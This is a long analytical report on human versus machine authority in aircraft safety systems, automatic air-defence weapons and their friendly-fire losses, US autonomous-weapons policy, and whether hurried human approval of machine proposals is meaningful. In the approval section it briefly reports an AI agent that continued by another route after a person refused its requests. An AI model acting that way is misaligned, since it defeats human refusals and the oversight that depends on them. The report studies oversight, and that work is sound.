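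Inagaki also tested the idea on a simulated heating plant, in a study reported in Scerbo and Mouloua's volume. Thirty students controlled the temperature while watching for leaking and broken pipes. Depending on the group, 100%, 90% or 70% of the computer's warnings were correct. Far fewer accidents happened when the computer could send a repair crew or shut down the plant by itself. But people helped to prevent unnecessary shutdowns, and they lost less water than the computer when the fault was a small leak, especially if the warnings were reliable. The computer did better with broken pipes. This fits the take-off model, in which a person's judgement is useful if there is time to use it.

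### Should a car warn the driver or brake?

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compare a warning with automatic braking when the car in front slows suddenly. Let *d* be the chance that the computer recognises the danger, *n* the chance that it notices the driver isn't braking, and *r* the chance that the driver responds properly to a warning. The chance of preventing a collision is then

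with a warning: d × n × r

with automatic braking: d × n

If *d* is 95%, *n* is 99% and *r* is 80%, a warning prevents 75% of the collisions and automatic braking prevents 94%.

False alarms are equally likely with both systems, but they do more harm when the car brakes, because the car behind may run into it. False alarms can also outnumber real emergencies. If a computer assesses a million safe situations for every dangerous one, and mistakes one safe situation in 100,000 for a danger, it will brake unnecessarily about ten times for every time it should brake.

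The computer can reduce these errors by waiting for more information, but a warning must come early enough for the driver to respond. Automatic braking doesn't have to allow for that reaction time, so a machine that acts by itself can wait longer than one that gives advice, and have better evidence when it acts.

In a driving simulator study by Inagaki and two colleagues, drivers readily accepted a car that braked when they had failed to. They were less willing to accept one that stopped them from changing lanes, even though it prevented more collisions than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people more easily accept a machine that does what they have failed to do than one that stops them from doing what they want. One compromise is to make the steering wheel stiffer, but not so stiff that a determined driver can't turn it.

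### Pulling up at the last moment

A fighter pilot who gets distracted or disoriented, or who passes out in a hard turn, can fly into the ground. Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of deaths among F-16 pilots, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, in the 2010s.

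The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and compares that path with a map of the terrain. According to Air Force Reserve Command, when the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot immediately rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until it is clear. It then returns control to the pilot. An earlier approach acted at a fixed altitude, which could be too late in a steep, fast dive. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Auto GCAS instead uses the time left before impact.

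The designers' first requirement was that the system must not make flying more dangerous. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that the system switches itself off if it can't verify which way up the aircraft is, because pulling "up" while upside down would steer the aircraft into the ground. The second was that it must not interfere unless a crash was imminent, because fighter pilots fly low on purpose and would have little patience with a system that kept interrupting them.

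In May 2016 a student pilot fainted during air combat training. AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* quotes him as saying he remembered only waking up and hearing "recover". By then an automatic system had rolled the aircraft upright and raised its nose, with a few thousand feet to spare. A veto window or a request for approval would not have helped, because he was unconscious.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with 12 saves since late 2014, involving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The company helped develop the system and sells the aircraft, but these saves are easier to verify than most claims about prevented accidents because automatic recoveries leave flight data. The count doesn't show how often the system took control unnecessarily.

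A much simpler machine might have prevented an airliner crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. When a ground warning sounded, the pilots immediately pulled up and applied full thrust, but forgot that they had extended the speed brakes, panels on the wings that slow the aircraft. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, argues that the aircraft should have retracted them automatically, since it is almost impossible to imagine why a pilot would want full thrust and speed brakes together. A machine with this authority would have helped the pilots climb, which they were already trying to do.

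### Two sets of orders over Überlingen

Airliners carry a system called TCAS that warns of other aircraft on a collision course. If both aircraft have it, their computers coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. According to Inagaki, the instruction comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, and pilots should respond within five seconds, which leaves hardly any time to consult a controller.

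On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone at two screens, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the automatic collision-avoidance system on both aircraft, told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The controller, who couldn't see these instructions on his screen, repeated his order. The Tupolev's crew obeyed him and the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided about 36 seconds after the first TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

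The two aircraft would probably have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS, or if both had followed the controller, who had told only one of them to change height. The danger came from having two sources of orders and no clear rule about which took priority. In 1914 the captain of the Dublin had missed the Goeben after conflicting orders from two admirals, but he had time to ask which to obey.

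German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important safeguard and TCAS as an additional aid. Two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people had already nearly collided in January 2001, when one crew followed a controller's mistaken order to descend while TCAS was telling them to climb.

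In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if it contradicts a controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict with the other aircraft is over.

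This rule gives TCAS more power than its place on the scale of automation implies. Inagaki puts TCAS at level 4 because it only suggests an action, which a pilot carries out. But a pilot who must normally obey has little left to decide. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the pilot keeps formal authority while the machine has most of the real authority. On some Airbus airliners, the autopilot can now fly the manoeuvre too.

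The rule couldn't help when a crew disobeyed anyway. At Überlingen, TCAS kept telling the Boeing to descend although the Tupolev was descending too. A later version of the software, which the Flight Safety Foundation dates to 2010, is better at recognising this situation and reversing the instruction to the complying crew.

### An aircraft that landed itself

In 2019 the American electronics company Garmin introduced Autoland, which can choose an airport and land a small aircraft if the pilot can't. Its first use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025, aboard a Beechcraft King Air B200 that had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. Thurber, in *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*, quotes the operator's statement that the plane suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. At that height, people without extra oxygen can become confused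 and pass out within minutes.

Garmin's Autoland system switched itself on and landed the aircraft safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. Neither pilot was incapacitated, although AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* notes that the system's automated messages reported that they were. According to Flying's *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*, the pilots chose to monitor the system instead of switching it off, because the flying conditions were difficult.

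The system had reasonably treated a loss of pressure as a sign that the pilots might need help, since a pilot short of oxygen may not notice that anything is wrong. The pilots could have taken control back at any time, so the false report didn't commit them to anything. It might have mattered more to the controllers, who had to clear the way for an aircraft they believed nobody was flying. One successful landing with two healthy pilots on board is weak evidence of how often the system would succeed without a healthy pilot.

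### Why has this worked, and when does it fail?

The three aircraft systems have a good deal in common.

| System | Trigger | Action | Likely cost of acting needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | The predicted path touches the terrain | Rolls upright and pulls up | An interrupted manoeuvre |
| TCAS | Another aircraft is seconds from a possible collision | Tells the pilots to climb or descend | A short climb or descent |
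| Autoland, as used in 2025 | The cabin loses pressure | Descends and lands | An unplanned landing |

Each system does one job, and instruments can measure its trigger. None has to judge what another person intends, as Commodore Jones had to at Monterey. Stock exchanges that halt trading after a steep fall in prices also rely on a measurable trigger. So do guns that fire automatically at fast-approaching missiles, although a gun's mistakes can kill.

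A needless action by any of the three usually does little harm, while a failure to act can kill everyone on board. By the earlier formula, L / (L + B), if a needless pull-up does a thousandth of the harm of a crash, the system is worth having even if it is right only about once in a thousand activations. In practice it has to be right much more often, because pilots will ignore or switch off a system that frequently interrupts them. A designer of a successor to TCAS told the Flight Safety Foundation that a system could in theory prevent every collision by alerting pilots constantly, but nobody could fly with it.

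Engineers can also rehearse these emergencies realistically, because the terrain in a test is the same as in an accident. Before the air force adopted Auto GCAS, a test team flew 141 hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries, ending among the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

But a narrow task and a measurable trigger are not enough. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down if a sensor showed it pointing too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two, and it could act again after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing hadn't described it in the pilots' manual. False readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes. The revised software compares both sensors, does nothing if they disagree,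 and acts only once each time the nose rises too high. Auto GCAS was already designed to do nothing when its sensors might be wrong.

Pilots can also work against a machine without realising it. As an Airbus A300 approached Nagoya, Japan, in 1994, a pilot accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. The pilot kept pushing the nose down to land, and the autopilot corrected for this as a disturbance by raising the nose, until the aircraft stalled and crashed. Inagaki describes the two as controllers with opposite goals, each pushing harder in response to the other. Designers can avoid this by making the machine give way when the pilot resists, but then a confused pilot can also override the machine when it is right.

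People become slower to act on their own when they are used to reliable help. In *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, Inagaki (2005) reports an experiment in which 20 students drove a simulated car with automatic speed control. In seven consecutive trials, an alert told them when the car ahead was braking too hard for the system to handle. In the next trial, the car ahead braked hard without an alert, and the students reacted significantly later than before.

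Pilots who rarely fly by hand can also lose some of their skill. One remedy is to give tasks back to them occasionally, but not too often. When experimenters switched a tracking task between a person and a computer every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, very short cycles made performance worse.

A person who only watches a machine is a weak safeguard. "Human operators are poor monitors," the aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett says in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, citing a report from 1951. She criticises designers for building machines that can't detect when they are reaching their limits and alert someone, so the supervisor has to wait for something to go wrong. In 1985 the autopilot of a Boeing 747 near San Francisco silently compensated for a failed engine while the crew concentrated on their falling airspeed. When the captain switched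 off the autopilot to fly by hand, the aircraft rolled over and dived about 32,000 feet before he regained control.

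## What have automatic weapons done with authority given in advance?

Armed forces have let some weapons fire by themselves for decades, even though a needless shot can kill their own side's pilots.

### How long does a crew have?

Anti-ship missiles often fly just above the waves, where the curve of the earth hides them. A radar ten metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at three metres when it is about 20 kilometres away. The missile then arrives in 67 seconds if it flies at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, or in 20 seconds if it flies at 1,000 metres a second.

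The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. Suppose they want to hit the missile while it is still five kilometres away, with an interceptor that averages 600 metres a second. The interceptor needs about eight seconds to get there, so they have to launch it that long before the missile reaches that point.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From first sight to impact | 67 seconds | 20 seconds |
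| From first sight until the missile is 5 km away | 50 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Flight time of the interceptor | 8 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Left to confirm, identify and decide | 42 seconds | 7 seconds |

A captain who is already at the screen has time to check what the contact is and give an order if it is the slower missile, but barely has time to hear the report if it is the faster one. If four of the slower missiles arrive together, the crew has about ten seconds for each.

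A short-range gun fires later, which leaves more time to decide but almost none to correct a miss. A gun with a range of two kilometres has about seven seconds to destroy the slower missile and two seconds to destroy the faster one.

### What do people decide beforehand?

A captain wants to give the gun a conditional order: "If a missile attacks, shoot it down." The gun can use only a fixed rule, so people have to define "a missile attacks" by speed, height and direction before the fight. The gun then follows that definition exactly.

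Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that US Navy ships have carried since 1980. In manual mode it finds and tracks targets, but a sailor has to fire. In automatic mode it fires by itself at anything that approaches the ship, could still hit it, and flies at a speed between two limits the crew can set. It doesn't signal aircraft to identify themselves.

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, controls longer-range missiles and can track more than a hundred contacts. Its crew programs it with conditions, called doctrine statements, that can combine a contact's speed, height, course and identity. In most modes a person still orders the launch, but in Auto-Special mode Aegis launches missiles at any contact that meets the conditions.

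Patriot is a land-based missile battery whose operators work in a van near the radar. Its computer classifies each contact, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. In semi-automatic mode, an operator approves each launch. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator stops it, and this mode is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation.

| Weapon | What people set in advance | Who allows automatic fire | How people stop it |
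|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Speed limits and mode | The ship's captain | A hold-fire button, or a return to manual mode |
| Aegis | Doctrine statements and mode | The ship's captain | A key that blocks all launches, or an order to hold fire |
| Patriot | Classification criteria, areas to defend and mode | Commanders, through the rules of engagement | An operator's veto, or an order to hold fire |

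In American air defence, "hold fire" also means that the crew must destroy any missile it has already launched, if possible. The crew can therefore call off an attack after launch, but only while the missile is in flight.

The gun's limits can be set correctly and still match something that is not a threat. On 25 February 1991, off Kuwait, Iraq fired missiles towards the American battleship Missouri, which released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. The Phalanx on the frigate Jarrett, in automatic mode, fired at the chaff and hit the Missouri with four rounds. Meanwhile, an officer on the British destroyer Gloucester had to decide whether a contact was a missile or an American aircraft returning at a similar speed. He judged it was a missile, and the Gloucester shot it down.

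### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were supposed to stop ballistic missiles. They were not generally tasked with shooting down aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), it had just begun its descent when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew's equipment sent the aircraft an identification request and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed both airmen.

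The crew had followed their rules. A Tornado descending to land met the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile. The inquiry found that these criteria were too broad, because programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide instead of those Iraq was known to have.

Several safeguards had also failed. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, which the cockpit instruments didn't show. The battery couldn't try the simpler, unencrypted identification code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. Eisenhower's instructions to his Atlantic commander had likewise treated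 silence as a sign of attack.

The minute could have been long enough for the computer to reclassify the Tornado. The UK Ministry of Defence concluded that it probably would have done so if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But the army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had taught them little about recognising false alarms. Waiting would also have risked their own lives if the contact had been a missile.

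On 2 April Patriots hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, instantly killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The computer had classified this contact as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the radar track was false, probably because of interference between Patriot radars. In his account, an officer at battalion headquarters told the battery to bring its launchers to "ready", meaning only that it should prepare. The battery was in automatic mode, so the launchers fired once they were ready, and the missiles homed in on White's aircraft.

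"Ready" therefore had a different effect from the one the officer intended. Churchill and Troubridge had similarly understood "superior force" in different ways, but this time nobody had hours to discover the misunderstanding.

In a third incident, between those two, a Patriot battery tracked an American fighter by mistake, and the pilot bombed its radar in response, according to Fox News. The pilot thought the battery was Iraqi.

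### The wrong rule for the war

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance and found three weaknesses. The identification equipment worked very poorly, as many exercises had already shown. The various air-defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic way of operating didn't suit the war.

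Automatic operation made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in the 30 days of the campaign Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60 batteries deployed, there were millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. The Defense Science Board observed that with so many chances, even very unlikely failures could kill people.

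The two aircraft shot down amount to one for every 20,500 sorties, a low error rate per flight. But they were also two of the eleven engagements, or 18%, because real targets were so rare. By the earlier formula, firing at all eleven was still worthwhile if stopping a missile prevented more than about two-ninths of the harm of shooting down an aircraft. One ballistic missile can kill dozens of people in a barracks, so automatic defence as a whole may well have met this condition.

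That calculation hides the problem with the Tornado, though. Patriot had separate rules for ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles. Under the anti-radiation rule, a battery shot down the Tornado and killed two airmen, and the board's summary doesn't record a battery shooting down any real anti-radiation missile. Commanders could have tightened that rule, or required a longer wait before firing, without weakening the defence against ballistic missiles.

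The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. This addresses White's death better than the loss of the Tornado, where an operator already had control and a minute to use it. More control helps only if the operator has different information from the computer's, or a reason to doubt the computer's information.

### When people made the decision

People made the worst mistake with any of these systems. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas. Iranian fighters also used the airport, and members of the ship's crew identified the airliner as an F-14 and reported that it was descending towards the ship and speeding up. About seven minutes after the plane took off, Captain Will Rogers fired two missiles at it, killing all 290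 people on board.

The ship's recordings showed that the Airbus had been climbing the whole time and sending a civilian identification code. The navy's investigators concluded that the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, had unconsciously distorted what they saw on their screens. Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the contact and deciding to fire. He did radio his superior, who agreed that he could fire if warnings failed. But the superior knew only what the crew had told him, so he could not provide an independent check.

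Rogers also had reason to fear waiting. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit the American frigate Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The Stark didn't fire, and its Phalanx was not in automatic mode, although the ship's structure might have blocked the gun's aim anyway. The navy then gave captains in the Gulf more freedom to defend themselves, which made them less likely to hold fire against a real attacker but more likely to shoot at an aircraft that wasn't attacking.

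People made a similar mistake in December 2024, when the crew of the cruiser Gettysburg misidentified two American fighters returning to their carrier in the Red Sea as enemy missiles. They shot one down and narrowly missed the other. Both aviators in the downed fighter ejected and survived. The navy's investigation, published a year later, faulted the captain's decision along with poor training and failures in the systems for identifying aircraft and sharing data.

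| Aircraft | What it was mistaken for | Where the mistake arose | Who or what fired | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | An attacking fighter | The crew misread correct data | The captain | 290 |
| Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | The computer's criteria were too broad | The crew, trusting the computer | 2 |
| F/A-18, April 2003 | A ballistic missile | The computer followed a false track | The battery, in automatic mode | 1 |
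| F/A-18, December 2024 | An anti-ship missile | The crew had a wrong picture of the situation | The captain | 0 |

The comparison doesn't show that either people or machines are safer. A rule that required a descending target would have spared the Airbus, because Aegis had measured its height correctly, but a rule to fire at anything approaching without a friendly military code would have destroyed it. Death tolls are little help either, since they depend mostly on how many people were on board. People and machines do seem to fail differently. Stress led the crew of the Vincennes to think the Airbus was descending when it wasn't. A computer wouldn't make that mistake, but it will apply an unsuitable rule to every aircraft that meets its conditions, in every battery with the same software.

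### How often have they worked?

Patriot's record against missiles in 2003 was good. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine engagements as successes, because enough other sensors had observed them, and judged the ninth a probable success. No attacking ballistic missile caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The full report is secret, but the use of other sensors makes this count more convincing than the army's claim after the 1991 Gulf War that Patriot had stopped most of the missiles aimed at Saudi Arabia. Congress's auditors found strong evidence of success in only about 9% of Patriot's engagements in that war.

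A larger test came in the Red Sea, where the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, attacked ships with drones and missiles from late 2023. In January 2025 Vice Admiral Brendan McLane said that American warships had fired nearly 400 munitions in defence, including 120 SM-2 missiles, 80 longer-range SM-6 missiles and 160 shells from their main guns. The navy reported no hits on its warships. In January 2024 a cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer Gravely before the ship's Phalanx destroyed it.

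These are the navy's own figures, and they count shots fired, not targets destroyed. They are strong evidence that the ships' defences worked as a whole, since a hit on an American warship would have been hard to hide. They are much weaker evidence about automatic fire, because the navy hasn't published how often its ships used it. Many of the targets were drones, and a slow drone spotted far away leaves time for a person to decide whether to fire.

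### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of a directive first issued in 2012, sets American policy on such weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator is watching and can override, so Phalanx and Patriot both fit it in their automatic modes.

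The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor contains the phrase "human in the loop". An article in War on the Rocks argues that the phrase is misleading anyway, because even ordinary weapons don't allow constant oversight after they are fired. On this view, the judgement that matters is the decision to authorise the weapon. This describes advance authorisation well, but it makes that judgement depend on how much the person making it knows about the conditions the weapon will meet.

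Several of the directive's requirements correspond to parts of a good advance order:

- A weapon must finish its attack within a period and an area that match its commander's intentions. Otherwise it must stop or ask an operator. This acts as an expiry, and Scharre (2023) noted that the limit on area was new and rules out weapons with no bounds in time and geography.
- Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off, which gives them a means of recall.
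- The armed services must watch for changes in a weapon's surroundings that call for new tests. Such a check might have caught the mismatch between Patriot's rules and the skies over Iraq.

The directive also covers wrongly failing to act. It calls for designers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", but states that this doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never firing.

New autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the forces can use them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in urgent cases. Defensive weapons like those on ships don't need it if an operator supervises them, they attack only equipment, and they protect crewed ships, vehicles or bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The 2023 version of the US policy extends the exemption to weapons defending uncrewed vehicles.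 Exempt weapons still undergo testing and follow the usual procurement rules.

The weapons are exempt because they protect people, usually from other machines, and nobody could approve each shot in time. But the exemption relies on human supervision, which is weakest when time is this short. In the example above, an operator has seven seconds to stop a launch against a fast missile, and in a saturation attack must divide that time among several targets. The limit to equipment also protects people less than it appears to. The Department of Defense's 2012 version explicitly barred such weapons from selecting humans as targets, but they could still target an aircraft with a pilot inside, because an aircraft counts as equipment.

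Another gap is that a weapon counts as semi-autonomous if its users *intend* to fire it only at targets an operator has chosen. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) observes that some weapons in service can act autonomously but are classed as semi-autonomous only because of policy. New instructions could therefore make such a weapon autonomous without any change to the machine. Outsiders would find such a change hard to check because, according to DefenseScoop (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons it has applied the directive to.

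### Is the policy changing?

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on military AI. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that it gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no revised text seems to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest available to the public.

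One aim of the memorandum is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter a week later, Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would protect American and allied troops if it shortened testing or gave operators less chance to use their judgement, and how a new directive would prevent friendly fire. The losses of 2003 support his concern, since more realistic tests might have exposed the broad criteria. But they don't show that every existing approval step is useful, and a slow process can leave troops without a defence they need.

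The armed forces are preparing to use many more such machines. The Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring together its scattered drone programmes and begin work by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

A U.S. Senate committee has approved draft limits on autonomous weapons and military AI, while the House version leaves more to the Pentagon. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it is uncertain whether the full Congress will pass the Senate draft.

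### May a supplier refuse?

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI to the Pentagon accept any lawful use of it. The AI company Anthropic wanted to keep its model, Claude, out of fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons. In February and March the Pentagon acted against the company, declaring it a risk to the military supply chain, and Anthropic went to court.

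NSPM-11 supported the Pentagon's position. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), contracts must prevent suppliers from disabling or weakening critical systems without the government's approval, and agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) states that commanders and agency heads remain accountable.

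The government has a good reason to insist that nobody outside the chain of command can switch off a weapon during a battle, because a crew with seven seconds can't deal with a supplier's objection. That reason is weaker against limits agreed before a sale, since a commander who knows that a program won't select targets can plan to use something else. The supplier may also know better than its customer how often the program makes mistakes, and a commander can be accountable for using a program without knowing enough to judge it. In 2003, the Patriot crews trusted software whose criteria didn't suit the war they were fighting.

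### International talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that these weapons still had no agreed international definition, though more countries and organisations were calling for regulation or a ban. In 2023, Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic named ten countries that had consistently resisted negotiating a binding agreement, including the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and Britain. These countries also invest heavily in such weapons, and any one of them can block a result because the talks work by consensus.

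Support outside that group is broad. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted by 166 to 3 for further consultations, and the negotiators had until the end of 2026 to finish their proposals. Their drafts would ban weapons that can't be used lawfully and limit others, for example by restricting the types of target and the duration and area of an operation. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has promoted similar limits since 2021, also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A ship's gun that fires only at missiles, close to the ship and for a short time, could remain legal under either approach.

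## Does human approval mean anything when there are only seconds to give it?

Many organisations require a person to approve a machine's proposed action before the machine carries it out, as at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. But a person with little time may rubber-stamp most proposals, approving them without examining them, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts.

### What approval would need

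A reviewer may have a high approval rate because most of the proposals are good. A better test for rubber-stamping is whether they refuse bad proposals more often than good ones. A reviewer who refuses one in ten of each is doing no better than chance. The larger the gap between the two refusal rates, the more informative the reviewer's approval is.

To create such a gap, a reviewer needs both information that the machine didn't supply and enough time to look at something that could change the answer. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute, but their main source of information was the computer that had misclassified the aircraft. According to an essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, reviewers who redo the machine's work lose most of the time it saved, but if they don't redo it, it is unclear what they add. It may help to have them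 check a few things the machine tends to get wrong, such as whether a photograph is out of date.

Reviewers must also understand what they are looking at. The essay cites Microsoft's "digital escorts", people in the United States who entered changes to government computer systems on behalf of more skilled engineers in China. ProPublica revealed the arrangement in 2025 and found that the escorts often didn't understand what they were entering.

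For human approval to mean anything, a refusal has to have an effect. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner describes refusing several of an AI agent's requests, only for the agent to carry on by another route.

Refusing shouldn't be much harder than approving, either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. Reviewers also need to know what harm a refusal would do to others. Refusing to fire at a missile may sink the ship, while refusing to bomb a warehouse may only delay the strike by a day, to allow another look.

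### Do hurried people rely more on the machine?

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked 316 people to prescribe medicines for imaginary sick aliens by working through sets of rules. The best medicine scored 100, an acceptable one 50 and a wrong one 0. Advice from an AI would have scored 70 by itself. Some participants saw the advice at once, some saw it only after giving their own answer, and some got none. One group had a clock and a recommended 60 seconds per patient, and the other had no clock.

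| | Score without clock | Score with clock | Followed poor advice without clock | Followed poor advice with clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66 | 51 | | |
| Advice first | 77 | 74 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first, then advice | 79 | 76 | 36% | 44% |

Time pressure made people rely more on the AI when its advice came first. But their scores fell by only three points, compared with 15 points for people who had no AI. Even in a hurry, people with advice scored slightly better on average than the AI would have alone. This advantage came from the half of participants who were less likely to follow poor advice, as the other half did not reliably beat the AI.

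A smaller experiment, in which the same people worked with and without time pressure, found no reliable increase in reliance on the AI under pressure. People who had been hurried kept working fast after the pressure was removed. Swaroop and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people relied less on an AI when they had less time to reconsider their own answer. Time pressure may favour whichever answer comes first, which in an approval system is the machine's.

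Specialists show a similar pattern. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts made half of their estimates in each round under time pressure. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct estimate after seeing its wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it did make the experts rely more on the AI and make larger mistakes.

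*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. In the easier rounds, when the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores. Cadets also paid more attention than civilians to whether the adviser had been thoroughly tested.

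That is encouraging for armies that train their officers well. But the civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Nobody did the main task without a time limit, so the effect of time pressure is also unknown. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure seems to include rounds in which people had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch, since the number of rounds counted roughly equals all the easier rounds with AI advice. It is poor evidence that people distrust machines.

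### Twenty seconds in Gaza, 1.2 seconds at Cigna

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to select suspected militants in Gaza as bombing targets. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day, and that he had "zero added value as a human".

The army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty commanders had decided to require. The army has published no record of review times, so outsiders have only anonymous officers' accounts and an official denial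 to judge by.

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023, from internal company documents, that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A program had flagged claims in which the treatment didn't match a list of accepted diagnoses, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the program was simple sorting software that sped up payments, and that nobody was denied care because the reviews took place after treatment. These objections don't explain how a doctor could examine a claim in 1.2 seconds.

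Cigna's doctors faced no external deadline, and if the officer's account is right, most of the reviewers in Gaza probably didn't either. A warship's crew may have only seven seconds because the missile is fast, but these reviewers had little time because their organisations wanted many decisions from few people. More reviewers or fewer decisions would have given them more time.

### The strikes on Iran

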